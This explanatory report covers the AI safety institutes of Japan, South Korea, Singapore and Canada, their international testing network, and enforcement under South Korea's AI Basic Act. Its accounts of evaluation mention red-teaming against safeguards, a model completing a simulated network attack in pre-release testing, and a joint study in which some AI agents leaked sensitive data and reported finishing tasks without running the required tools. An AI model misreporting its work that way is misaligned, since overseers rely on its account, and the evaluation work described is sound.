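# The AI safety institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, and their international network

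## What the four institutes are and why they are not regulators

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and failures. Britain set one up in 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed in 2024, in that order, and all four belong to a ten-member international network that first met in San Francisco that November. Their governments gave them researchers, some money and a role in international talks, but no power to make companies do anything.

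A regulator is a public authority that can impose legally binding requirements and enforce them. If testers find, a week before launch, that a new model will explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, a regulator with the right powers can act on the finding, but an institute can only pass it on. Kim Myung-joo, who directs the South Korean institute, described his position in similar terms in an interview published by Kim Dong-won as *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026). The institute assesses the risk and supplies evidence, and companies and the government then decide whether to release the model and whether to restrict some of its functions.

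### The terms, and three separate powers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability at the time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves when someone misuses or attacks it. The testers usually run the model themselves, repeatedly. Kim Dong-won reported in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (2026) that testers at the Korean institute check whether a model could help with a cyberattack, whether it gives out information on biological dangers, and whether they can get around the developer's safeguards. Pre-release testing is evaluation before the developer releases the model to users. It is the most useful kind because the developer can still reconsider the release, but it is also the hardest to arrange because only the developer has the model.

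People who call for a government to "regulate" AI may mean any of three powers, and a law can grant one without the others.

- **Demanding information.** The authority can require a developer to hand over test results, incident records or technical details. It learns about the pathogen problem, but the model may still go on sale.
- **Ordering a correction.** The authority can require the developer to repair the safeguard, usually by a deadline. Whether the model stays available in the meantime depends on the statute.
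- **Stopping a release.** This is deployment authority: the legal power to delay or forbid the release of a model, or to end it once the model is out.

The four institutes hold none of these themselves. Some of the ministries around them hold one or two, so it matters which body is meant.

### Japan

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) was set up in February 2024, after the Hiroshima AI Process, a round of G7 talks on advanced AI that began in May 2023. Its secretariat sits inside the IPA, a public agency for information technology that answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Government policy is made above the institute. Slides from July 2026 (J-AISI, 2026) show a council under the Cabinet Office that reviews policy and, below it, a steering committee under the institute's executive director that assesses projects. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, including those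 for health, farming, policing and defence, along with five research and technical organisations, including the IPA. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, previously worked at IBM Japan and is still group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo.

The institute's three tasks are to help the government with research, evaluation methods and standards, to serve as a meeting point for Japanese industry and universities, and to work towards agreement with its counterparts abroad. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety broadly, including fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and counts psychological and economic harm among the risks. Much of the institute's output is guidance on how to evaluate a system, attack it on purpose to find its weak points (red teaming), manage data quality and respond to an incident, and on what a chief AI officer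 should do. The institute also helps the economy ministry maintain the AI Guidelines for Business, which companies follow voluntarily.

J-AISI's division of labour with Japan's ministries makes it safe to infer that it has no regulatory power. Its role, according to its slides, is to "support public and private sector initiatives". According to the status report, the ministries issue "policies and directives", on which the institute bases its investigations and its work on standards.

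As of March 2026, J-AISI had about 30 staff, including part-timers. The institute itself compared this with roughly 200 at the British institute and 60 each at the American one and the EU's AI Office. A December 2025 cabinet plan had already called for roughly doubling the staff. The institute's budget is less clear. Kim Dong-won reported in September 2026, using figures from a Korean lawmaker's office, that Japan's budget in this area was above 80 billion won after a supplementary budget, but the figures did not show the institute's share separately.

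J-AISI is unusually frank about its own design. It describes itself as a "virtual organization" in which many bodies take part, each with its own rules and systems for handling information, and says the layers of governance above the staff make it "difficult to respond flexibly and promptly". It adds that AI specialists are scarce and that restrictions on civil servants' terms of employment make hiring them even harder. In the same report, it counts its place within a government agency as an advantage because it can promote national policy directly from there. Both may be true, since closeness to a dozen ministries gives a small technical team access to policymakers but also requires it to coordinate with all of them, in a field where the institute itself estimates that products turn over monthly or quarterly.

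### South Korea

South Korea's institute grew out of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. That month the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced that it would open at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body. Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) quotes him giving the reason that large companies were driving a wave of innovation, "but we cannot ignore our anxiety over associated risks to our society".

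By the time the institute opened in Pangyo, south of Seoul, on 27 November 2024, the emphasis had moved to business. "We will be a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency," its first director, Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, told reporters, according to Asia Business Daily. He also promised that Korean AI companies would meet no obstacles when they went abroad. At the opening ceremony, in front of the firms whose products he would be testing, he said the institute would support local companies by minimising risks that could hold back their competitiveness, "rather than working as a regulatory body", according to the Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches*. This is the plainest statement of non-regulatory status at any of the four institutes.

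Those firms were also partners in a consortium for research, policy work and evaluation, which 24 companies, universities and institutes joined that day. Its members included the internet companies Naver and Kakao and the telecoms group KT. Kim Myung-joo said they would share solutions so that safety rules did not become obstacles. The week before, in San Francisco, he had talked with European officials about how Korean firms might get exemptions from regulation when entering the European market.

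The institute has kept to that position. In his November 2026 interview with Kim Dong-won, the director said that domestic evaluation must not add another burden for companies, and that he wants other countries to recognise results obtained in Korea so that companies do not have to repeat similar tests in each market. But the institute's work is expanding to involve the public. It plans to open a portal, perhaps early in 2027, where people can report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the responsible agency. Together with the science ministry, it has also recruited 80 volunteers to report errors and dangers. The director argues that this work is needed because AI agents now carry out tasks as well as answer questions, so a person who has never used AI can be harmed by a task that someone else gave an agent.

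The South Korean institute has a small staff and budget. It began with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to 18 by January 2025 and eventually to about 30. Its 2026 budget is 8.9 billion won, compared with about 121.6 billion for the British institute and 23.2 billion for the American one. The evaluation office has six people to test models and a seventh who deals with law and norms. It has five servers with graphics processors for running AI models, two of them rented from a commercial cloud. Kim Dong-won reported these figures from documents that the science ministry and the institute gave to Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party lawmaker. Lee's office judged the equipment inadequate for testing the largest models, which have trillions of parameters, or models that run without safeguards.

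Lee was arguing that the law should give the institute its own budget and control over its own appointments, which it lacks as an affiliate of ETRI. One comparison in circulation, between Korea's six evaluators and Japan's 31 staff, helps his argument but may considerably overstate the staffing gap. The six work in a single office of the Korean institute, while 31 is close to J-AISI's entire headcount, including planners and standards experts. The American staff figure is also uncertain: Lee's office counted 34 people, while J-AISI had counted about 60. The budget gap is too large for discrepancies like these to explain.

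### Singapore

On 22 May 2024, Singapore's government designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), as its AI safety institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre had opened in 2022 to work on "trust technologies", such as methods that let companies share data without exposing personal information. Lam Kwok Yan, a computing professor at NTU, is executive director of both the centre and the institute, according to SCAI's *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government site.

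This arrangement makes the AI safety budget hard to state. The centre runs on a grant of S$50 million over five years from the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* lists the grant as starting in October 2022, about 19 months before the designation. The grant also pays for industry projects and training, so the share that goes to AI safety is presumably well below the full amount. The centre aims to train 100 research and development specialists in digital trust, but this target does not show how many people work on AI safety.

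IMDA is a regulator. It is a statutory board, a government agency with its own founding law, and it licenses companies in the industries it oversees. IMDA (2024) introduces part of its work with the words "As a regulator". Singapore AISI's *About Us* describes IMDA as the "overall government agency" for the institute. IMDA develops baseline policy, represents the institute in dealings with other governments, and shares the technical work with the centre. Lee Wan Sie runs AI governance and safety at IMDA and is also the institute's head for policy. In that role she sets the direction and priorities of the institute's research and engineering, according to OECD's *Wan Sie Lee*.

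So the institute works very close to a regulator without being one. GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* describes IMDA as the regulating agency and the Digital Trust Centre as the designated institute. The institute's tasks cover testing methods, safe design and deployment, ways to deal with AI-generated content, and governance research. According to IMDA's *About Trust Technologies*, it is to give "science-based input" to IMDA's "work in AI governance". It has studied failures that appear only outside English, leaks of data by AI agents, and people's emotional dependence on AI. None of this work involves approving a product. As in Japan, the institute's non-regulatory status follows from its mandate, and in Singapore the split between university and agency makes this easier to see. IMDA's power to license firms in one industry does not give it power over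 the release of AI models.

### Canada

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI, also the abbreviation of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) started on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It belongs to the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). According to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister responsible for AI, a dedicated office in the department coordinates policy and handles international relations. The research is done outside that office, in two streams.

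In one stream, researchers propose the projects and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, runs the programme. The government awarded CIFAR C$27 million for this stream, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). If all of that comes from the institute's original C$50 million, more than half of its budget goes to research led by outside scholars. In 2025, CIFAR committed C$2.4 million of its award to 12 projects. One team is building a system to help civil society groups detect coordinated disinformation, another studies the risks of companion chatbots, and a third assessed the reliability of 11 leading models. Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto direct this programme, but not the institute as a whole.

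In the other stream, the government chooses the projects and the National Research Council, the federal research agency, carries them out. The briefing lists 13, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for AI models. The stream also includes joint tests with institutes abroad. This stream is the closest to what the other three institutes do, whereas the CIFAR stream looks more like an ordinary research council with a theme. The institute as a whole amounts to a small policy office with two research contractors, so counting only the office's staff would badly understate how many people do its work.

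The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute says its goal is to advance the science so that governments can understand the dangers of advanced AI and "act on the risks". It leaves that action to governments and provides research, tools and guidance, such as a July 2026 note on what evaluators should disclose about their tests. This is clearly a description of an adviser, though it includes no express denial of regulatory power.

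### The reasons at the time

The founders explained the institutes' purpose more readily than their lack of powers. In Korea they mainly cited exports, as the director's opening-day remarks show. In Canada they cited trust. When the government announced the institute, it said that greater trust in AI through responsible adoption would "secure Canada's AI advantage" (quoted in Khan 2024, *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). The ministerial briefing a year later explained that people will not adopt a technology they distrust, so research that makes AI safer also helps it to spread. Japan's institute likewise aims to address risks and drive innovation.

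Singapore's version of the argument is the most developed and the oddest. IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* (2026) quotes Lee Gang, who runs a local AI company, as saying that most providers "just develop and launch", and that perhaps one in ten asks how to evaluate a system properly. IMDA concludes that safety cannot depend on providers doing the right thing voluntarily, yet it proposes to treat testing as infrastructure rather than compel it, with public tools and methods that make testing cheap and credible. It argues that assurance done well "does not slow innovation, but enables it". Lee Gang supplies some evidence for this, saying that his clients ask why they should believe a safety evaluation and that IMDA's name helps to persuade them. The approach helps providers who want to reassure customers, but it does much less about the perhaps nine in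 ten who never ask how to evaluate their systems properly.

An institute that exists partly to help companies sell has a reason to go easy on them, but its findings are useful to customers only if it does not. None of the founders said how they would deal with this conflict. The institutes' advisory role also has an advantage, because they depend on companies' goodwill and a company has less to fear from showing an unfinished model to an adviser than to an authority that could ban it.

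Although their institutes were not regulators, South Korea and Canada were still considering binding AI rules in 2024. On the day he disclaimed regulatory power, Kim Myung-joo also said he hoped that the National Assembly would pass the AI Basic Act, South Korea's framework law on AI, and that it would be compatible with the EU's. Canada's government announced its institute as part of a package that included a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. In both countries, the idea was that the rules would come from elsewhere and the institute would supply the technical knowledge behind them.

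To do that, the institute needs models to test, and its founders gave it no way to get them. Two years on, Kim Myung-joo said the main remaining task was to get access to models before release. He told Kim Dong-won that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to evaluate something, and that access will have to come through diplomacy and changes to the rules.

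## How the institutes test models by agreement, alone and together

If an institute cannot demand a model, the simplest option is to wait for its release. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run the model. Other models stay on the developer's servers, but once they are on sale an institute can open an account like any other customer. To get access before release, the institute needs the developer's consent.

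The route also affects what testers can learn. Testers who have the weights can keep one version, repeat a test exactly and remove safeguards to see what the model can do without them. Testers using an ordinary account see only what customers see, and the developer may change the model between two runs. A cooperative developer can supply a version without filters, but is not obliged to.

South Korea's institute has tested models only after their release. From January 2025 to April 2026 it evaluated 42 models from Korea and abroad, according to Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. All 42 were already on the market. The science ministry acknowledged in August 2026 that the institute had never tested a model before release, and Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) added that Korea had no legal or institutional channel for receiving one early.

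Three months later the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, told Kim Dong-won that the institute had taken part in checks at Kakao and the National Assembly before they began using AI, and had evaluated models from the government's programme to build Korean foundation models. This is compatible with the earlier account, although it sounds different. A check before parliament starts using an assistant covers one installation, and the underlying model may have been on sale for months. The Kakao check may have been closer to pre-release testing, since Kakao also develops models, but the director did not describe it as a test of an unreleased model.

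### What the agreements with developers contain

The Japan AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, on 29 October 2025. According to the summary in its *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), the two sides agreed to exchange information and best practices on how companies evaluate their models' capabilities, limits and risks. They also agreed to keep discussing trends and to work on tools and benchmarks that other countries could use. The summary does not mention access to models, before or after release.

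Anthropic described the memorandum in similar terms when it opened its Tokyo office that week, as collaboration on evaluation methods and on monitoring trends. In the same announcement, it mentioned its formal agreements with the American institute and its continuing work with the British one, and said the two institutes had jointly evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. It reported no comparable test from Japan.

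A memorandum with OpenAI followed on 29 May 2026, and its wording is even weaker. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026), the parties agreed to exchange views and share insights, with the aim to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity. The institute's summary does not mention access either.

South Korea signed three such agreements in about two months. The science ministry signed with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and with Anthropic in mid-June, and the institute itself signed with OpenAI that same week. The OpenAI agreement covers methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields. Digital Today reported that the two sides would settle the tasks and timetable later. The Korean plans include somewhat more testing than the Japanese ones. Lee Na-yeon reported that the institute and OpenAI would jointly run evaluations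 using the institute's own Korean-language benchmark data. The agreement with Anthropic includes attack tests on AI agents and an assessment of misuse risks in a Korean-language context, according to Digital Today (2026).

These plans could produce useful work, but they had not solved the access problem. Seven weeks after the June signings, the ministry admitted that there had been no pre-release tests, and in November the director said access was still the task ahead.

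In Britain, a closer relationship with a developer produced findings that people planning a network's defences would want before a model launches. OpenAI gave the British institute a model before release, and the testers had it attack a simulated company network, where a full attack took 32 stages. The model completed the attack in two of ten attempts, Money Today reported. The testers estimated that a human expert would have needed about 20 hours.

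Even this access is not secure. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let the British institute test its new models. For Anthropic, it would have been the second refusal within a month. In October, after reports that the White House had restricted Britain's early access, the country's AI minister announced that it would continue, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. So a government may have to persuade Washington as well as the developer. Britain's access came into doubt even though its institute is well staffed and has a record of joint work with the American one, and the four smaller institutes have less to bargain with.

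### What the testers run

Japan's main contribution is a free, open-source evaluation tool, which J-AISI released in September 2025 with the datasets included. J-AISI had already published guides to evaluation and red teaming, but companies needed specialist knowledge to turn the guidance into test questions. The tool does this for them. A company can run it on its own system or adapt the code for its own industry.

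About ten companies joined a task force the following month to tell J-AISI where the tool did not fit their business, and the institute planned to use their comments to draw up improvements from the 2026 financial year onwards. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) lists the dangers that make such testing worthwhile, including harm to users and society and damage to the reputation of developers and providers. Because the tool is voluntary, the risk to reputation is probably the better argument for using it.

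This arrangement avoids the access problem because the company tests its own system, but the institute sees a result only if the company chooses to share it. A developer that finds a serious fault can fix it or keep quiet. J-AISI intends to do more of its own testing. In its plans from March 2026, it wrote that it "will start building" an environment for third-party evaluation, which it would then use to study the misuse of frontier models. Japan's ability to examine the most capable models independently was therefore still at an early stage.

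The Korean institute runs tests itself, and its director, Kim Myung-joo, says the work is getting harder. A model may score differently on the same safety question in Korean and in English, so a foreign result does not show for certain how it will behave in Korea. Fixed questions also reveal little about how an AI agent will act. To test an agent for cyberattack risk, testers must put it in a virtual environment and watch whether it can find a weakness, get into a system and reach a target. The director told Kim Dong-won that these runs are long and must be repeated, so they take more computing power.

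He does not expect the institute to do all of this. Judging whether a model helps to make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from judging whether a chatbot is addictive for teenagers, and he wants private firms to specialise. He has also asked the government for a facility, cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could use the institute's hardware and tools. The stated purpose is to stop an accident during a test from spreading. If it is built, it might also ease the access problem a little, at least with domestic firms, because companies would have their own reason to bring models in.

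### Who sees the result, and what happens next

The institute did not share its evaluation results with outsiders at first. In January 2025 Kim Myung-joo said in an interview, Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*, that it would keep them confidential. He pointed out that institutes used different criteria and tools and that international standards would have to come first. This is a good reason, since a bad score on an unproven test could unfairly damage a company. According to Lee Na-yeon, people in the industry suspected another reason, that published scores would show how far Korean models lagged behind American ones.

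The exception was a good result. In December 2025 the science ministry announced what it called the country's first AI safety evaluation, which the institute had carried out on Kakao's model Kanana Essence 1.5 with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body. Kanana beat Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both rivals dated from 2024, so the ranking does not show how Kanana compared with the other models on sale by then.

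When the institute listed its 42 evaluations in May 2026, it named the models and the subjects of the tests but gave no scores. The next month, Kim Myung-joo said the institute would from then on publish as much as possible unless the company objected, and that it might hide a model's name on request. This is an improvement, but it lets companies veto publication, which is the only sanction an institute has, and those with the worst results have the most reason to do so.

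The ministry defends Korea's record by comparing it with those of other countries. It told Money Today that Britain had published only two evaluations of commercial models, both with the United States, and that Japan, Singapore, Canada and several others had published none. The count looks too low, at least for Britain, because the same article describes the British report on OpenAI's model and the simulated network. The claim is easier to believe for Japan, Singapore and Canada, if one leaves out the joint exercises described below.

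Suppose the Korean testers find that a model already on sale gives usable help with a cyberattack. They can tell the developer, inform the ministry and publish, subject to the veto. The developer may fix the fault, dispute the method or do nothing. The AI Basic Act, not the institute, determines what the ministry can do next. If the developer had refused access before launch, the testers could have started only after the launch, when users already had the model.

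### The network's founding and mandate

The basic case for a network is that nine governments and the EU's executive do not all need to invent the same tests. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, governments issued the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. Six months later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met for the first time in San Francisco. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which was the first chair.

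In its mission statement the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) calls its members "technical organisations". They aim to advance AI safety, help governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest solutions. They named four areas of work:

- **Research:** advancing the study of risks and capabilities, and sharing the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** building common best practices, possibly through joint exercises and by sharing results from tests at home.
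- **Guidance:** finding shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
- **Inclusion:** sharing information and tools with countries at all levels of development.

Each of these carries the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the whole list applies only "in line with our mandates". The text also describes what members "plan" and "intend" to do. A member can therefore withhold any test result without breaking a promise.

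The phrase about mandates is also useful in practice, because the members have different powers. Most are advisers, but the European Commission, which holds the EU's seat, is in charge of the law, as J-AISI notes. The Japanese and Canadian institutes would not have had the power to carry out a commitment to act on findings, and wording that ruled out enforcement might have embarrassed the Commission.

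At the launch, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, including $1.8 million a year for four years from South Korea, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The members also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, though reproducibility proved the hardest to achieve.

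### What the joint tests found out about testing

In a joint testing exercise, several members run the same tests on the same models and compare their methods and results. They do this mainly to find out whether two competent teams get the same answer.

The members finished their pilot in time for the San Francisco meeting. American, British and Singaporean experts led the tests of Llama 3.1 405B, which needed no permission because Meta had published the model's weights. They tested general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucination, which means adding things that are not in a text the model has been given. The U.S. Department of Commerce presented the outcome as a lesson about testing rather than a verdict on Llama. Small differences in method could change the results, and so could techniques for making a large model run more efficiently, so two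 institutes might publish different scores for what they believed was the same model.

Singapore led the next exercise, which the members first described in February 2025 and reported in full that June. They gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Both people and another language model graded the answers.

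The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm, but so did the reliability of the automatic grader. If the grader misreads answers in Telugu more often than in English, for example, some of the apparent difference between the two languages comes from the grader. The participants concluded that they needed translations adapted to local culture, clearer instructions for human reviewers and stricter checks on automatic graders. This matters in practice for Singapore, Japan and Korea because their citizens use these models in languages that an American developer is less likely to test thoroughly.

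In the exercise they reported in July 2025, members turned to testing AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The participants tested a mixture of open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. Testing agents was so new that they concentrated on problems of method and did not try to rank the models.

South Korea and Singapore continued this work as a pair in the first half of 2026. They tested whether agents leak data while following ordinary instructions, with no attacker involved. Some agents looked up, passed on or disclosed sensitive information through errors of judgement. Agents that were good at the task did not reliably protect the data. Some also reported finishing a job without having run the tools it required, which is a problem for testers who rely on an agent's own account. The report,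 published on 15 June, was in effect the Korean institute's first with detailed figures, according to Lee Na-yeon. It identifies the models only as A, B and C, so a company choosing an agent could learn about the risks from it but could not tell which product to avoid.

### A new name and a new coordinator

J-AISI lists five meetings up to early 2026.

| Date | Place | Main result |
|---|---|---|
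| November 2024 | San Francisco | Launch, mission statement and pilot test |
| February 2025 | Paris | Sharing of methods, centred on joint tests |
| July 2025 | Vancouver | Reports on the language and agent exercises |
| December 2025 | San Diego | New name |
| February 2026 | India | Agreement document on evaluation |

In San Diego the members dropped the word "safety" and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Two leading members had already dropped the word from their own names. The American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one the AI Security Institute. The network's change may have been a retreat to keep the US government comfortable, but it may also have been a move to a more accurate label, since the joint exercises had studied measurement from the start. The programme of work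 did not obviously change with the name.

The United States chaired the network at its launch, but by July 2026 Britain was its coordinator, according to slides from J-AISI.

At the India meeting the ten members published a document on what they agreed about evaluation and what remained open. They agreed, among other things, that an evaluation should have a clear purpose. A test of whether a model can help an expert attacker needs different models, prompts and pass marks from a test of whether a customer-service bot leaks addresses, and a score reported without its purpose is easy to misuse. J-AISI reports that discussion continued on practical use cases and the future direction of measurement. It also concluded that it must work out with others how to handle problems that technology alone cannot solve.

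Since then, the visible activity has been between pairs of institutes. J-AISI had already noticed members exploring bilateral technical work, and the Korean-Singaporean report is one result. The Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 researchers and engineers, according to Akinai Kanehiro's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026). The Korean side presented its work on attacking models that handle images and sound as well as text.

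### Methods without decisions

The network can be criticized for producing methods but never decisions. In two years of joint work it has not declared any model unsafe, and it has no procedure for doing so. Its members would answer that they never intended it to. They founded it as a forum for "technical alignment" on research, testing and guidance, and meeting together cannot give advisers a power that most of them lack at home.

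That answer is fair as far as it goes, but settling methods before decisions also makes good practical sense. The pilot showed that details of the set-up could change a score, and a government that blocked a product because of such a score would soon be arguing about the set-up. Korea's hope that other countries will accept its test results also depends on settling methods first.

Countries also gain influence by helping to develop test methods. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다*, described how discussion of AI safety was narrowing to the countries and companies that own frontier models, and how those companies were moving into work on evaluation methods and safety standards. Japan, Korea, Singapore and Canada have a better chance of shaping those standards through the network than alone.

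The criticism is stronger on access. Common testing methods do not help an institute that has no model to test, and the mission statement does not commit members to share unreleased models or to ask developers for them jointly. The American and British institutes have tested models before release, but the network's terms do not require them to share their findings with the other eight members.

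## South Korea's AI Basic Act and who can enforce it

South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding, and the science minister is responsible for enforcing it. The institute that tests AI models there cannot enforce it. The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The president signed the enforcement decree only the day before, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). The decree sets thresholds and criteria that the Act leaves open.

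Lawmakers say 80 to 90 percent of the Act promotes industry, according to Seungmin Helen Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The rest places duties on companies that develop AI or sell services built on it.

### What the Act gives the institute

Article 12, the institute's legal basis, lets the science minister run an AI safety institute to protect people's lives, physical safety and property from AI risks. The institute's tasks are to define and analyse risks, study policy, develop evaluation criteria and methods, work on safety technology and standards, cooperate with other countries, and help with the safety duties that Article 32 sets for the largest models. None of these tasks gives the institute the right to enter a company's premises, see a model or give an order.

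The Act covers the safety institute separately from investigations and fines. In the official headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026), the institute appears in the chapter on governance, alongside a policy centre and the presidential AI strategy council. Investigations and fines come much later, in Articles 40 and 43.

### Duties on the largest models

Article 32 applies only to an AI system that meets three conditions at once:

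- Its training used at least 10^26 computing operations in total.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It is likely to have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

A summary by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), and a submission from the software industry association BSA, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), both give the figure as a running total. Helen Lee describes it as a rate per second, which is a different quantity.

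A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life cycle. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister.

Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that when the Act took effect, the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the conditions for these duties. That view will be harder to hold as developers use more computing power. But the other two conditions call for judgement, so the ministry could still find that Article 32 does not apply to a model that passes the threshold of 10^26 operations.

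By August 2026 the ministry had drafted a binding notice on how companies must carry out these duties. Under the draft, a company would have to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. Within seven days of that report it would have to describe its first response, and within 15 days it would have to explain the cause, the damage and its plan to prevent a repeat. BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice because a ministry review group, launched in March, was still discussing whether to change Article 32 itself.

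### High-impact AI and labels

The Act imposes a separate set of duties based on what a system is for, regardless of its size. High-impact AI means a system that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in one of the areas that Article 2 lists. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, these areas include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, police use of biometric data, hiring, loans and the grading of schoolchildren.

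Companies must check whether a product is high-impact, and can ask the minister to confirm whether it is. For a high-impact product, they need a risk management plan, a plan for explaining the AI, measures to protect users and a human supervisor. They must publish the main points and keep the records for five years. Assessing a product's effect on fundamental rights is voluntary, but public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

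This category was also almost empty in practice. In January 2026 the government said that no domestic service belonged in it, although self-driving vehicles at level 4 or above might later. According to Jie, officials had fully automated systems in mind. But the definition in Article 2 does not mention full automation, so a company whose software ranks job applicants for a human recruiter has some reason to be unsure whether its software belongs in the category.

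The labelling duties affect many more companies. A provider of generative AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and mark the output as AI-generated. For most output a machine-readable mark is enough, but a deepfake needs a label that people can clearly recognise. Some or all of the duties do not apply if the use of AI is obvious or the company uses it only internally.

### Orders, fines and the missing power to stop a release

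The minister can open an investigation after learning of a suspected breach or receiving a complaint, as Shin & Kim explain. If there is a breach, Article 40 lets the minister order the company to stop or correct it.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Officials presented fines as a last resort for companies that ignore an order, but Shin & Kim write that a company can be fined directly for failing to give users advance notice or, if it is a foreign company that needs a representative in Korea, for failing to appoint one. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) adds a third breach, refusing a government inspection.

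The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, until 22 January 2027 at the earliest, and officials said they might extend it. The grace period covers investigations, corrective orders and fines. Until it ends, the ministry will investigate only in very exceptional cases, such as those involving a death or a violation of human rights.

No article requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. This includes Article 30, which covers support for verification and certification, and Article 33, which covers whether a product counts as high-impact. The Act also does not provide for the recall or withdrawal of a model. The minister can demand information and order a correction but has no express authority over deployment, and the Act gives the institute no role in deployment decisions.

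The one arguable point is whether an order to "stop" a violation could suspend a service. A violation is a breach of a duty, such as the duty to assess risks or label output, and a company can normally end it by complying while the model stays on sale. If a developer refused to assess its model, the minister might argue that suspending the service was the only way to stop the breach. That argument is probably untested because enforcement is largely on hold, and a developer that defied the order would still face a fine of no more than 30 million won.

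### An example

Suppose a Californian company with no office in Korea offers Koreans a chatbot. Its model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and the ministry accepts that the other two conditions of Article 32 are met.

The company must appoint a representative in Korea if, in the previous year, it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won or AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or if it averaged more than a million Korean users a day over the last three months of that year. A start-up that suddenly succeeds could therefore go for months without a representative, while a large developer would need one from the start.

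The company must then assess and reduce the model's risks, set up its incident system and send the results to the science minister, through the representative if it has one. It must also tell users that they are dealing with AI and mark the output. Article 32 does not require the minister's approval before launch.

The institute can test the chatbot once it is on sale, but needs the company's consent to test it earlier or examine it more closely. It has no right of its own to the results that the company filed. The minister could perhaps share them with the institute, since Article 39 deals with delegating authority and entrusting tasks.

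If the company files nothing, the minister can investigate, order it to comply and fine it if it refuses. The maximum fine is 30 million won, which is 0.3 percent of AI revenue for a company that only just meets the 10 billion won threshold and would be trivial for a leading developer. The order could still matter, because a company that wants Korean government contracts or good relations with the ministry has other reasons to obey.

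The Act is harder to enforce against a company that has done everything it requires. A company might assess its model, add safeguards and file its results, only for the institute to find that the chatbot still explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The minister could order the company to do more on the grounds that it had not reduced the risk enough. But the company could reply that it had carried out each step, and the Act gives the minister no separate power to act on the danger itself.

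### Too weak or too vague

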